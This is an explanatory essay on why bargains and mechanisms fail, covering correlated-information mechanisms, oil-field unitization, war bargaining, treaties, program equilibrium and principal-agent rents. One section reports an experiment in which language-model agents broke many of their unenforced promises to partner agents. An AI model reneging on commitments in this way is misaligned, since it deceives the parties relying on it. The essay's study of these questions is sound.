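The town example assumed that a household's value gives no clue to its neighbours' values, but a household on a smoky street probably expects its neighbours to want cleaner air too. In the 1980s, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean dropped this assumption and showed that a mediator can use even a slight correlation between values to remove almost all information rents.

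*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives an example with two people. In dollar terms, a project costs $800 and is equally likely to be worth $0 or $1,000 to each of them. If their values are independent, no voluntary mechanism that pays for itself can guarantee that the project goes ahead whenever at least one of them values it at $1,000.

Suppose instead that each person thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has the same value. The mediator makes anyone who reports $0 take a bet. They receive $1,000 if the other person also reports $0 and pay $2,000 if the other reports $1,000. Someone whose value is $0 breaks even on average. Someone whose value is $1,000 but who reports $0 expects to lose $1,000, which is enough to deter the lie.

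Weaker correlation requires larger bets. If the chance of having the same value is 51% instead of two-thirds, the same deterrent requires a bet that pays $24,500 or costs $25,500. Such a bet does not work if people dislike risk or cannot afford to lose, and they may collude on what to report.

Neeman's deeper objection is that the bet reveals only what people believe about their neighbours. Those beliefs show how much people value the public good only if everyone with the same beliefs values it equally. Some people on a smoky street expect their neighbours to want clean air but don't care about it themselves. The bet cannot distinguish them from the neighbours who do care, so free riding returns. Neeman proved that the probability of providing the public good then again falls to zero as the group grows. Hellwig also considers such mechanisms highly fragile, because the designer has to know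 how people's beliefs depend on their values.

*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) obtains a more hopeful result without requiring anyone to risk their own money. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plant earns $600 for each of 100 residents. Its smoke does $1,000 of damage to some residents and none to the others, and the affected share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the plant offered $1,000 to everyone who claimed damage, everyone would claim and the plant could not pay.

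Suppose the plant instead offers each claimant $50,500, but only if all 100 residents claim. An affected resident puts the chance that everyone else is affected at about 2%, so the offer is worth $1,000 on average. An unaffected resident puts it at about 0.02%, so a false claim is worth only $10. Paying unaffected residents $10 removes their incentive to claim falsely, and the average cost is $505 per resident, which is less than the $600 the plant earns.

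Pesendorfer proved that schemes like this can achieve efficiency in large groups, but they relax independence and require the budget to balance only on average. In the example, the plant earns $60,000 but would owe over $5 million about one time in a hundred. The rest of the time, affected residents would get nothing. If the budget must balance every time, Pesendorfer finds that the plant still operates with positive probability in large groups, but he does not claim full efficiency.

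### Charging for access

A town can keep people who don't pay out of a swimming pool, but it can't stop them from breathing the town's air. Norman showed that exclusion makes it possible to provide some public goods in large groups, and that a fixed fee is then close to the best voluntary mechanism. People can join if they pay the fee, and the project goes ahead if the fees cover its cost, so nobody has a reason to lie about how much they value it or to regret joining.

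Even if the town could exclude households that didn't pay, fees would not cover the $400 project. With the same spread of values, a fee of $500 would attract half the households and raise $250 per household in the town, the most any fee could raise. A project that cost $200 per household could go ahead with a fee of about $276, but 28% of households would stay out, even though letting them in would cost nothing. The town would lose about 13% of the possible gains, whereas it would lose nearly all of them if it could not exclude anyone.

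### Paying people according to public outcomes

*The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes "Coasean transfers", which do not require anyone to report what they know. The paper considers activities that benefit others, such as spending on cybersecurity. Firms that spend more than the average receive money from firms that spend less. Each payment is the gap between the firm's spending and the average, multiplied by a price that depends on a public outcome, such as how stable the network turns out to be.

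If three firms spend $8 million, $10 million and $12 million and the price is 30 cents per dollar of difference from the average, the first firm pays $600,000 and the third receives it. Differences from an average always add up to zero, so the budget balances. Each firm uses its private information when it decides how much to spend. For harmful activities the price is negative, and Andrei and Garlappi apply this version to an AI arms race in which firms invest too much.

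The scheme achieves "team efficiency", the best outcome possible when people act on their own information without passing it on. This can fall short of the first best. Everyone would vote for the scheme before receiving their private information, but some may expect to lose once they have it. Andrei and Garlappi give conditions under which that support lasts. If those conditions don't hold, a regulator would have to sign firms up before they receive their information or compel them afterwards. The regulator would also have to observe each firm's actions and decide how much society values the outcome.

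### Why oil firms could not agree

The timing of consent made a large difference in American oil fields. Several firms often hold leases over the same underground reservoir. Oil flows between the leases and belongs to whoever extracts it, so each firm has a reason to drill before its neighbours do. This rush wastes money on wells and lowers the reservoir's pressure, which leaves much of the oil trapped. The firms can avoid the waste through unitization, in which one firm runs the whole field and the others take fixed shares of the revenue and costs. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that early unitization would recover two to five times as much oil in fields where dissolved gas pushes the oil to the wells.

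Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, studied why firms so often failed to agree. In 1975, fully unitized fields produced only 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's. (Lehrer and Neeman cite the case as their most striking example, but describe the remaining 60% and 80% as shares of fields instead of production.)

The main obstacle was private information about what each lease was worth. A firm learned about its own part of the reservoir by drilling, and its engineers interpreted the results using company records that rivals could not check. In negotiations over the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Firms also had to fix their shares permanently when they signed, because after unitization nobody could tell which lease the oil had come from. A firm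 that thought its lease was undervalued could do better by waiting, and others held out for concessions.

Partial agreements were expensive. Firms on the Slaughter field in Texas ended up with 28 separate units and drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing them. These wells cost about $156 million and were not needed for production. Economists can imagine many ways to get firms to reveal what they know, but Libecap and Wiggins found that these did not appear in practice.

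Texas required unanimous agreement to run an oil field as a single unit. Oklahoma allowed 63% of the parties to force the rest to join, which made participation less voluntary, and a larger share of its production was unitized than in Texas. Wyoming had the largest share of the three. Most of its oil was on federal land, where participation stayed voluntary but the government encouraged firms to agree during exploration, before drilling showed whose lease was best. Firms could accept a simple formula at that stage because none of them yet had private information showing whether it favoured them.

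The same interests that blocked private agreements also influenced the laws, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. A 1973 Texas bill would have let 75% of a field's owners seek permission to unitize it. The Texas Observer (1973) reported that the bill's supporters estimated unitization could recover another 9 billion barrels, and that one of its strongest opponents was a state senator who was also an independent oil producer. According to *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization*, the relative influence of large and independent firms does not fully explain why Texas and Oklahoma passed such different laws.

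The oil fields are also an imperfect test of Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem, because the firms disagreed about the value of the same oil, whereas the theorem concerns people whose valuations are independent. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of private information than for that of the number of parties, although Lehrer and Neeman cite later case studies by Libecap in which both mattered.

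### The AI Layoff Trap

Bargaining can also fail among many parties when none of them has private information. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the sector. Each firm keeps all its wage savings but bears only part of the lost sales.

With one set of the paper's illustrative values, scaled to dollars, a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest in the sector, so the sector loses $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of this. Automating a task also has an integration cost, which rises steadily from $0 for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm therefore automates every task with an integration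 cost below $65, or 65% of its tasks. All seven would make more profit if they all stopped at 35%.

More capable AI makes the problem worse in this model. If AI also produces more per task than a worker, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a proposal to give each worker an AI agent that bargains for compensation. Severance pay would reduce the excess automation because displaced workers would spend some of the money. But most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which take no part in negotiations between a firm and its own workers. An agreement among all seven firms would solve the problem, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it would not hold, because each firm could gain by breaking it and rivals could not observe how much that firm had automated. They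 propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the $30 of lost sales that falls on other firms.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. This holds within their model, but it depends on assuming that firms cannot write enforceable contracts about automation. Yet the model also assumes that every firm can see how automation affects sales, and the tax requires the government to measure each firm's automation. They reply that a tax authority can demand payroll and procurement records that rivals cannot.

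Enforceable contracts might not be enough, because a firm could refuse to sign. Compared with no automation, an agreement among all seven firms raises each firm's profit by $6.13 per task, counting all of its tasks, while automation without an agreement raises it by only $1.63. If one firm stays out and the other six adjust their agreement to suit themselves, the outsider gains $9.13 and the six gain $4.75 each. The six could threaten to abandon the agreement unless everyone signs, but doing so would cost each of them $3.12. An outsider who expects them to keep the agreement without it will stay out, as in Dixit and Olson's argument. A second firm then has the same reason to leave, and the departures can continue until only two or three firms remain.

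The size of the problem also depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the excess automation disappears, and if they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think full recovery is unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses. The basic model has a single sector, identical firms and owners who spend nothing in that sector, although extensions relax some of these assumptions. It measures welfare in money, so it understates what consumers gain when AI lowers prices. The paper shows how firms that foresee the damage could still automate too much, but it does not estimate whether they are doing so.

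## What happens when no one can enforce the agreement?

The seven firms in the last model could limit their automation by contract if a court would enforce it. Two governments in a dispute have no court that can compel either one, and neither do citizens who make a bargain with their ruler. Agreements like these last only while each party prefers keeping them to breaking them.

### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

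War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. In his example, two states must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

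Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. If a state would win with probability *p*, the range runs from *p* minus its own cost of war to *p* plus its rival's cost, all measured as shares of the prize. The range always exists if war is costly, the prize is divisible and the leaders don't enjoy gambling. Fearon set aside leaders who reason badly or who benefit from wars while others bear the costs. His remaining possible explanations for war were private information, commitment problems and indivisible prizes.

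#### Private information

Suppose one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing what war would cost its rival. It thinks any cost from $0 to $40 is equally likely. A demand for $50 is safe, because even a rival that could fight for free would gain nothing by refusing. If the first state demands $60, there is a 25% chance that the rival's cost is below $10 and it fights. Otherwise, the rival gives in. The larger demand yields $52.50 on average, more than the safe $50, so the first state accepts the risk of a war that neither side wants.

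The first state would learn nothing if the rival announced its cost of fighting beforehand, because every rival would like to seem willing to fight. Fearon proved that adding this kind of talk to his model changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the first state does not choose its demand at random. A state may have to take a step that could lead to war before anyone believes it is willing to fight.

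Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japan could not simply tell the Russians this, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

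This explanation has weak points. If leaders often had private information about their strength, an opponent's refusal to back down should make them less confident of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, and suggested that limited reasoning may cause more of the disagreements about strength than private information does. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed on heads.

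#### Commitment problems

States can also go to war even when they agree about everything, including who is likely to win. Suppose two states will divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is declining and has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year.

The declining state can expect $140 if it attacks now. If it waits, a war next year will be worth nothing to it, so the rising state can demand practically all of next year's $100. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's $100, the declining state does better by attacking. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining state $75 in each year, because the rising state would then get $50 in total instead of the $20 it can expect from war. But the rising state cannot bind itself to hand over the second $75, so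 even cleverer leaders, who would see the problem sooner, would still fight.

In this kind of war, Fearon points out, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

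A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. In the original $100 example, suppose whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55, so each side needs at least $55 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide. If the attacker wins 65% of the time, each side needs only $45, and a narrow range of stable agreements remains. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely eliminate this range, and mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing it.

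#### Indivisible prizes

Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to split. But rivals could take turns, pay each other or draw lots, and Fearon cites Mafia families who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He therefore found indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war than the other two. Powell (2006) argued that fighting over an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. If two states toss a coin for a throne worth $100, each expects $50, compared with $30 from war. But once the toss is over, the loser has nothing and could still get $30 on average by fighting, so it has a reason to break the agreement.

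### Why rulers cannot sell their power

A political version of the Coase theorem would imply that even a selfish ruler adopts good policies, because the people who benefit can pay the ruler to adopt them. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2003) argued that the theorem fails in politics because no outside authority can hold the powerful to their promises.

Suppose a ruler earns $40 million a year from a monopoly. Ending it would raise everyone else's income by $100 million a year, so the citizens offer the ruler $60 million a year to open the market, which would leave both sides better off. But a ruler who stays in power can take the money and then restore the monopoly or seize the new businesses. If the ruler instead steps down in return for a pension of $60 million a year, the new government can stop paying it. Neither side can trust the other's promise, so the monopoly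 continues and the country misses out on a net gain of $60 million a year.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports the main prediction. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could commit and when the group had to redistribute political power to use that ability.

Krier, who expects AI agents to make private bargaining much easier, accepts that a ruler can always go back on a deal. But he argues that transparency would make this politically more difficult, because it is harder to steal something that has a clear price and a public record. He also wants AI to audit public spending, look for corruption and monitor regulators in real time.

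Auditing deters a breach only if the penalty after discovery is large enough. Suppose a ruler would gain $50 million by breaking a promise, and citizens who found out could make the ruler lose $80 million, for example by moving their businesses abroad. If they discover half of all breaches, the expected penalty is $40 million and the ruler breaks the promise. If they discovered every breach, the expected penalty would be $80 million and the ruler would keep the promise. But if the citizens can inflict a loss of only $30 million, even perfect auditing won't deter the ruler.

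Krier's reply is therefore strongest in countries where courts, voters or investors can already punish the government. Transparency may also increase the penalty, since people who all see the same breach can more easily protest together. But a ruler who controls the auditing system may be able to switch it off. Krier expects the state to become gradually more automated, and a ruler who needs fewer officials and soldiers has less to fear from their refusal to obey. He also says his system needs a state to enforce the contracts that AI agents make, so it depends on a party that nobody else can hold to its word.

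### When repetition can replace a court

Parties who deal with each other regularly can punish a breach by refusing to cooperate in future. In the earlier example of two factories, the reward for mutual cooperation (*R*) is 3, the temptation to cheat (*T*) is 5 and the payoff when both defect (*P*) is 1. Suppose the owners face this choice every month with no fixed end date, and each will switch off their own filter for good if they discover the other has cheated.

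Let *δ* be the value an owner places on a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. It is between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the owner is impatient or one of the factories might close. If the punishment begins *k* months after the cheating does, a cheater gets *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on. Cooperation is at least as good if:

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T*(1 − *δ*^*k*)/(1 − *δ*) + *δ*^*k* *P*/(1 − *δ*)

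This simplifies to:

*δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

| Temptation (*T*) | Months until punishment (*k*) | Lowest *δ* at which cooperation lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.87 |

The threat is credible because an owner who expects the other to leave the filter off does best by leaving their own off too. For the same reason, the owners may never start cooperating, however patient they are. The threat is also so severe that one mistaken accusation ends cooperation permanently.

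More capable technology could make the agreement easier or harder to sustain. Owners with a *δ* of 0.9 can tolerate a delay of up to six months when the temptation is 5, but only two months when it is 9. Better sensors would help them by shortening the delay, but a new process that made cheating more profitable would reduce the delay they can tolerate.

Repetition no longer sustains cooperation when one act of cheating can end the game. Suppose an owner who cheats can drive the other out of business and then earn 5 every month forever. The punishment never arrives, so *k* is infinite and *δ*^*k* is zero for any *δ* below 1. Patience no longer helps, because a patient owner values the permanent gain highly as well as long cooperation.

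Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Tit-for-tat strategies are useless to them because the victim does not live to retaliate. Between states, a first strike that disarms the other side would also prevent retaliation.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

When many countries share a problem, those that punish others by withdrawing cooperation also hurt themselves. The economist Scott Barrett studied the consequences in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He assumed that a treaty's members choose the policy that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

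In a simple version of this model, ten identical countries can each reduce a pollutant. Every unit of reduction is worth $1 billion to each country. Reducing *q* units costs a country *q*²/2 billion dollars, so each unit costs more than the last. Without a treaty, each country reduces its pollution by one unit and ends up $9.5 billion better off than if nobody had acted. If all ten join a treaty, each reduces pollution by ten units and gains $50 billion. But a country that leaves this treaty gains $81.5 billion, because the other nine still make reductions of nine units each.

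The treaty therefore loses members until only three remain. Each of them gains $11.5 billion, the same as it would get by leaving. A fourth country would gain $14 billion by joining but $15.5 billion by staying out. The three-country treaty raises the total gain for all ten countries from $95 billion to $143 billion, out of a possible $500 billion.

Barrett also considered cases where extra reductions become less valuable as the total rises. Many countries may then sign, but only when full cooperation would bring them little more than acting alone would. He reached a similar conclusion for repeated games. Members can threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats, but when the gains from cooperation are large, they would also lose a lot by carrying out the threat, so they will be tempted to forgive the cheat. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has changed what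 countries do.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, seems to contradict this. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, and production of the main chemicals fell almost to zero. The protocol banned members from trading these chemicals with countries that had not joined, and from importing some of those countries' products that contained them.

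In the ten-country example, trade measures could make the full treaty stable. If a country that left lost $4 billion of trade benefits with each of the nine remaining members, it would gain only $45.5 billion, less than the $50 billion it gets by staying. But the members have to be willing to carry out the threat, and trade restrictions usually cost both sides. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also stopped production from moving to non-members and protected manufacturers in member countries from foreign competition, which made the threat more believable.

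The protocol had other advantages. Substitutes turned out to be fairly cheap, rich countries paid poorer ones to adopt them, and American officials estimated that controls would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. These advantages make it hard to say how much of the protocol's success came from the trade measures.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. He modelled 15 regions and found that without penalties, the only stable coalitions did very little to cut emissions. Small tariffs were enough to sustain a large club at a carbon price of $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton, participation was low even with a 10% tariff.

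Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate with tariffs, and said that trade law would have to change to allow the penalties. A tariff can substitute for a court only if members trade heavily with the outsider and remain willing to bear their share of the cost. It would have little effect on a country that expected to gain more from breaking the agreement than all its trade is worth.

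### Commitment through readable code

Two parties might be able to cooperate in a single encounter if each could see exactly how the other would decide. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both factory owners could submit the same program, which runs the filter if the other owner's program is identical and leaves it off otherwise. Each then gets 3. An owner who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other owner's program leaves its filter off. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the owners play only once. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support a wide range of other outcomes, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves.

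Requiring identical programs is fragile, because a stray comment in one would end cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust version in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and the rest of the time it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them.

Both versions assume that the code each party reads is the code that will run. If the factory owner can replace the program after the other side has inspected it, the owner is no longer committed. So although readable code can replace a court's judgement about what a contract means, someone still has to control the computer, or the parties need some other way to prove that nobody has changed the program.

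The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* notes that a current AI system's rules for bargaining may exist only implicitly in its learned behaviour. In that case, its developers could not simply read them out and compare them with a rival's.

Commitments can clash even when both sides can read them perfectly. If two programs each refuse any split of $100 that gives their owner less than $60, they will never agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more general version, in which two very capable systems have different standards of fairness. One may want the largest total gain and the other a more equal division, and they cannot settle which standard to use by being more intelligent. They could negotiate over the standard, but each choice favours one of them, so they face the same problem again. They may also start with different beliefs about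 which threats are bluffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that sufficiently reasonable systems might settle on a common standard, but sees no guarantee that developers will produce such systems.

### Contracts that AI agents negotiate for themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can use contracts to solve a commitment problem. Two agents each cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so an agent often needs its partner's help. Each agent gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over, and is told to maximise its own score.

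In the main version, the agents could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Wyse and colleagues ran six models, all released in 2025, on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The agents broke 32% of their promises on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 1% to 94%.

The agents could also negotiate a contract before the game began. In one version, a separate language model turned their agreement into a structured list of squares and payments, which both agents had to approve. The game then made the payments automatically, and an agent that could not pay lost all its points. With these contracts, the average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

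Whether a contract helped depended on its form. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a structured one, and 46% with one in ordinary language, which the separate model interpreted move by move. The two types of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough. But agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed and accepted fewer additional trades, often reasoning that the contract already gave them what they needed.

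On boards where only one agent needed help, structured contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68%. The stronger agent did not gain significantly, even though it could have demanded something in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed such opportunities and settled for more balanced terms.

The experiment shows that these models could often write useful contracts when the game enforced them by making the payments and imposing the penalties. It does not show that the models could create enforcement themselves. Each pair also played only once per board, so the agents had no chance to build a reputation. Most of the results come from a single run on each board, and Wyse and colleagues did not test different models against each other.

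### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Some bargains are possible only while the parties are uncertain about the future, just as a homeowner has to buy insurance before the fire. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research organisation Forethought applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Forethought considers the possibility that AGI will give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could take control of nearly all future resources.

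In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have a 50% chance of gaining this advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries are risk-averse and value each tenfold increase in resources equally. The gamble is therefore only as good for each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

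Both countries would accept an equal split as long as neither thought its chance of winning was above about 92%. A country that was clearly ahead would refuse, so Forethought sees a reason to negotiate early. But a country that signs early may later find it misunderstood what it was giving up.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also thinks that early negotiators have an advantage. AI developers today cannot easily tell which arrangement would favour them, so they have less reason to fight over the terms and a clearer interest in avoiding conflict. More capable successors would know what they stood to gain or lose from each option.

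Signing an agreement early does not make it enforceable later. Consider a country with the same preferences that would be left with 1 unit if it tried to seize everything and failed. It would keep the agreement until it was about 92% sure of success, and beyond that point it would do better to break it. If it succeeded, nobody could punish it, so sanctions and damage to its reputation would no longer matter much.

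Forethought discusses several ways to prevent this. The two countries could grow in step, so that neither could ever gain a decisive advantage from a single breach. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations, roughly as in past nuclear arms control. This would restore the conditions for repeated cooperation, but it fails if a country can build a decisive capability in secret.

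Another option is to put AI systems in charge of responding to breaches. A country could install a system that retaliates proportionately even when its leaders would prefer to back down, or one that damages the country's own assets if the country breaks the deal. Like the readable programs, these systems work only if the other side can check what they will do. The two countries could also build a joint military force under the control of AI systems designed to uphold the treaty. Such a force would have to be strong enough to defeat either country, so both would have a powerful motive to capture it. Forethought hopes that joint design could make the systems hard to tamper with and easy to verify, but nobody has yet built anything like this.

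A more modest agreement could cover only some resources or expire after a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier for governments to sign while they were unsure what the continent was worth. But a deadline also gives each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the new negotiations, and the agreement may break down before it expires. Forethought is unsure whether any of these arrangements would hold between great powers, but is more hopeful than not.

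## Why do the people hired to run a mechanism not simply carry it out?

Even a country that means to keep a treaty must rely on inspectors to find out whether the others are keeping it. Every mechanism needs people in such roles, such as a mediator who collects reports or an auditor who measures a factory's emissions. They are agents of the parties that rely on them, but they have interests of their own.

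A principal cannot simply order an agent to do the job well, because the agent has private information. Economists call it hidden action when the principal cannot see how carefully the agent works, which creates moral hazard, and hidden knowledge when the agent knows something the principal does not, such as what the job costs.

### An inspector whose care nobody can see

The factory's neighbours hire an inspector to make sure it runs its filter. A careful inspection means climbing the chimney, which costs the inspector $10 in time and trouble. The neighbours can't see whether the inspector climbs it, only the next day's reading from an air sensor on the school roof. The reading is clean 80% of the time after a careful inspection. It is still clean 60% of the time after a careless one, because the wind often carries the smoke away from the school.

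Suppose the inspector's pay can depend only on the reading and cannot be negative. The neighbours then do best to pay a bonus for a clean reading and nothing for a dirty one. Care raises the chance of earning the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make up for the $10 of trouble. A careful inspector then earns $40 on average, which leaves a rent of $30 after subtracting the $10. The neighbours cannot avoid paying this rent, because a careless inspector would also make $30 on average by collecting the bonus 60% of the time.

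The rent can prevent worthwhile work. If a careful inspection is worth $25 more to the neighbours than a careless one, that justifies its $10 cost, but they would have to pay $40 for it, so they do without.

Fines would solve the problem if the inspector could afford them and didn't mind the risk. The neighbours could pay $20 for a clean reading and charge the inspector $30 for a dirty one. A careful inspector would then earn $10 a visit on average, which just covers the trouble of being careful, and a careless one would earn nothing. But even a careful inspector would pay the fine after one visit in five, and someone who dislikes risk would want extra pay to accept that.

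A better sensor also helps. Suppose the neighbours move it to the mouth of the chimney, where the wind matters less. The reading is still clean 80% of the time after a careful inspection, but only 30% of the time after a careless one. The bonus falls to $20 and the rent to $6. In general, if care costs *c* and raises the chance of a clean reading from *q* to *p*, the bonus is *c*/(*p* − *q*) and the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*).

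| What the neighbours measure | Chance of a bonus with care | Chance without care | Bonus | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading from the roof | 80% | 60% | $50 | $40 | $30 |
| Two independent readings from the roof, both clean | 64% | 36% | $36 | $23 | $13 |
| One reading from the chimney | 80% | 30% | $20 | $16 | $6 |

The neighbours will now buy the careful inspection, since it costs them $16 and is worth $25 to them. Better measurement makes the problem smaller, but the inspector keeps some rent as long as a careless inspection sometimes goes unnoticed. These figures are also for an inspector who cares about money and effort but not about the neighbours' air. Some agents, whether people or AI systems, may have other motives.

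The second row shows that another imperfect reading can help too. In *Moral hazard and observability*, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1979) gave an exact condition for when adding imperfect information improves a contract that otherwise depends only on the result. Roughly, the information must reveal something about the agent's effort that the result doesn't. A second sensor with its own random errors meets this condition, but a copy of the first sensor's reading does not.

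### A firm that alone knows its costs

Hidden knowledge creates a similar rent even when the principal can see everything the agent does. Suppose a town buys treated water from the only company that can supply it. The company's cost is equally likely to be $4 or $6 per unit, and only the company knows which. An extra unit is worth $10 to the town minus the number of units it already has, so the town should buy six units if the cost is $4 and four if it is $6.

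Like the factory with the cheaper filter, a low-cost company can pretend to have high costs. If the town paid $24 for four units, the company would make $8 by doing this. The town can reduce that profit by buying less from any company that claims high costs, because a company that lies then overcharges for fewer units.

| | Units from a low-cost company | Units from a high-cost company | Low-cost company's profit | Town's average gain | Total average gain |
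|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town knows the cost | 6 | 4 | $0 | $13 | $13 |
| Town does not know and buys the same amounts | 6 | 4 | $8 | $9 | $13 |
| Town does not know and buys what suits it best | 6 | 2 | $4 | $10 | $12 |

In the last row, the town deliberately buys too little from a high-cost company. It gains $1 on average, but the company loses $2. If the higher cost were $7 instead of $6, the town would do best to buy nothing from a high-cost company, even though three units would be worth buying.

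David Baron and Roger Myerson solved the general version of this problem in 1982. In their model, the regulator can also give weight to the company's profit, and the more weight it gives, the less it cuts the quantity. A town that valued the company's profit as highly as its own gain would buy the efficient amounts and accept the rent.

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator never learns the company's costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a regulator that can read the company's accounts but can't tell whether high costs are due to bad luck or poor management. Suppose a treatment plant is equally likely to cost $80 million or $100 million to build. In either case, the managers could save $10 million by working hard, which they would do for $6 million.

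A fixed price gives the company every reason to save, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. But an unlucky company won't accept less than $96 million, and at that price a lucky one makes $20 million. If the town reimburses whatever the company spends, the town pays $90 million on average, but the managers have no reason to save.

The town can do better by letting the company choose between a fixed price of just over $76 million and full reimbursement. A lucky company takes the fixed price and works hard, while an unlucky one takes reimbursement and doesn't. The town pays about $88 million on average, compared with $86 million if it had known the costs from the start. Laffont and Tirole found that such a menu is best in their more general model, where less efficient companies usually keep part of their savings instead of none.

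### Sharing the output of a team

Inspectors often work in groups, so no one can tell from the result whose carelessness let the smoke through. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether team members could solve this problem by sharing what they produce.

Suppose ten inspectors run a practice as equal partners. A partner who puts in effort *e* adds *e* to the practice's weekly income and bears a personal cost of *e*²/2, both in thousands of dollars. The efficient effort is 1, because beyond that, extra effort costs more than it adds. But each partner receives only a tenth of the income they add, so each stops at an effort of 0.1. The practice earns $1,000 a week instead of $10,000. After subtracting the cost of their effort, the partners together gain $950 a week instead of $5,000.

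Unequal shares wouldn't solve the problem, because each partner would work efficiently only if they received the whole of any extra dollar they produced. A partnership of ten would then have to pay out $10 for every extra dollar it earned. This is the budget-balance problem again, and Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can absorb the difference.

The partners could sign a contract that splits the income equally among them if it reaches $10,000 and gives it all to an outsider if it falls short. If the other nine work fully, a partner who does the same gains $500 after the cost of effort, while one who slacks off gets nothing. The partners could hardly enforce this penalty by themselves, because after a bad week all ten would rather share the money than throw it away. Holmstrom suggests that this gives an advantage to firms whose owners and workers are partly different people.

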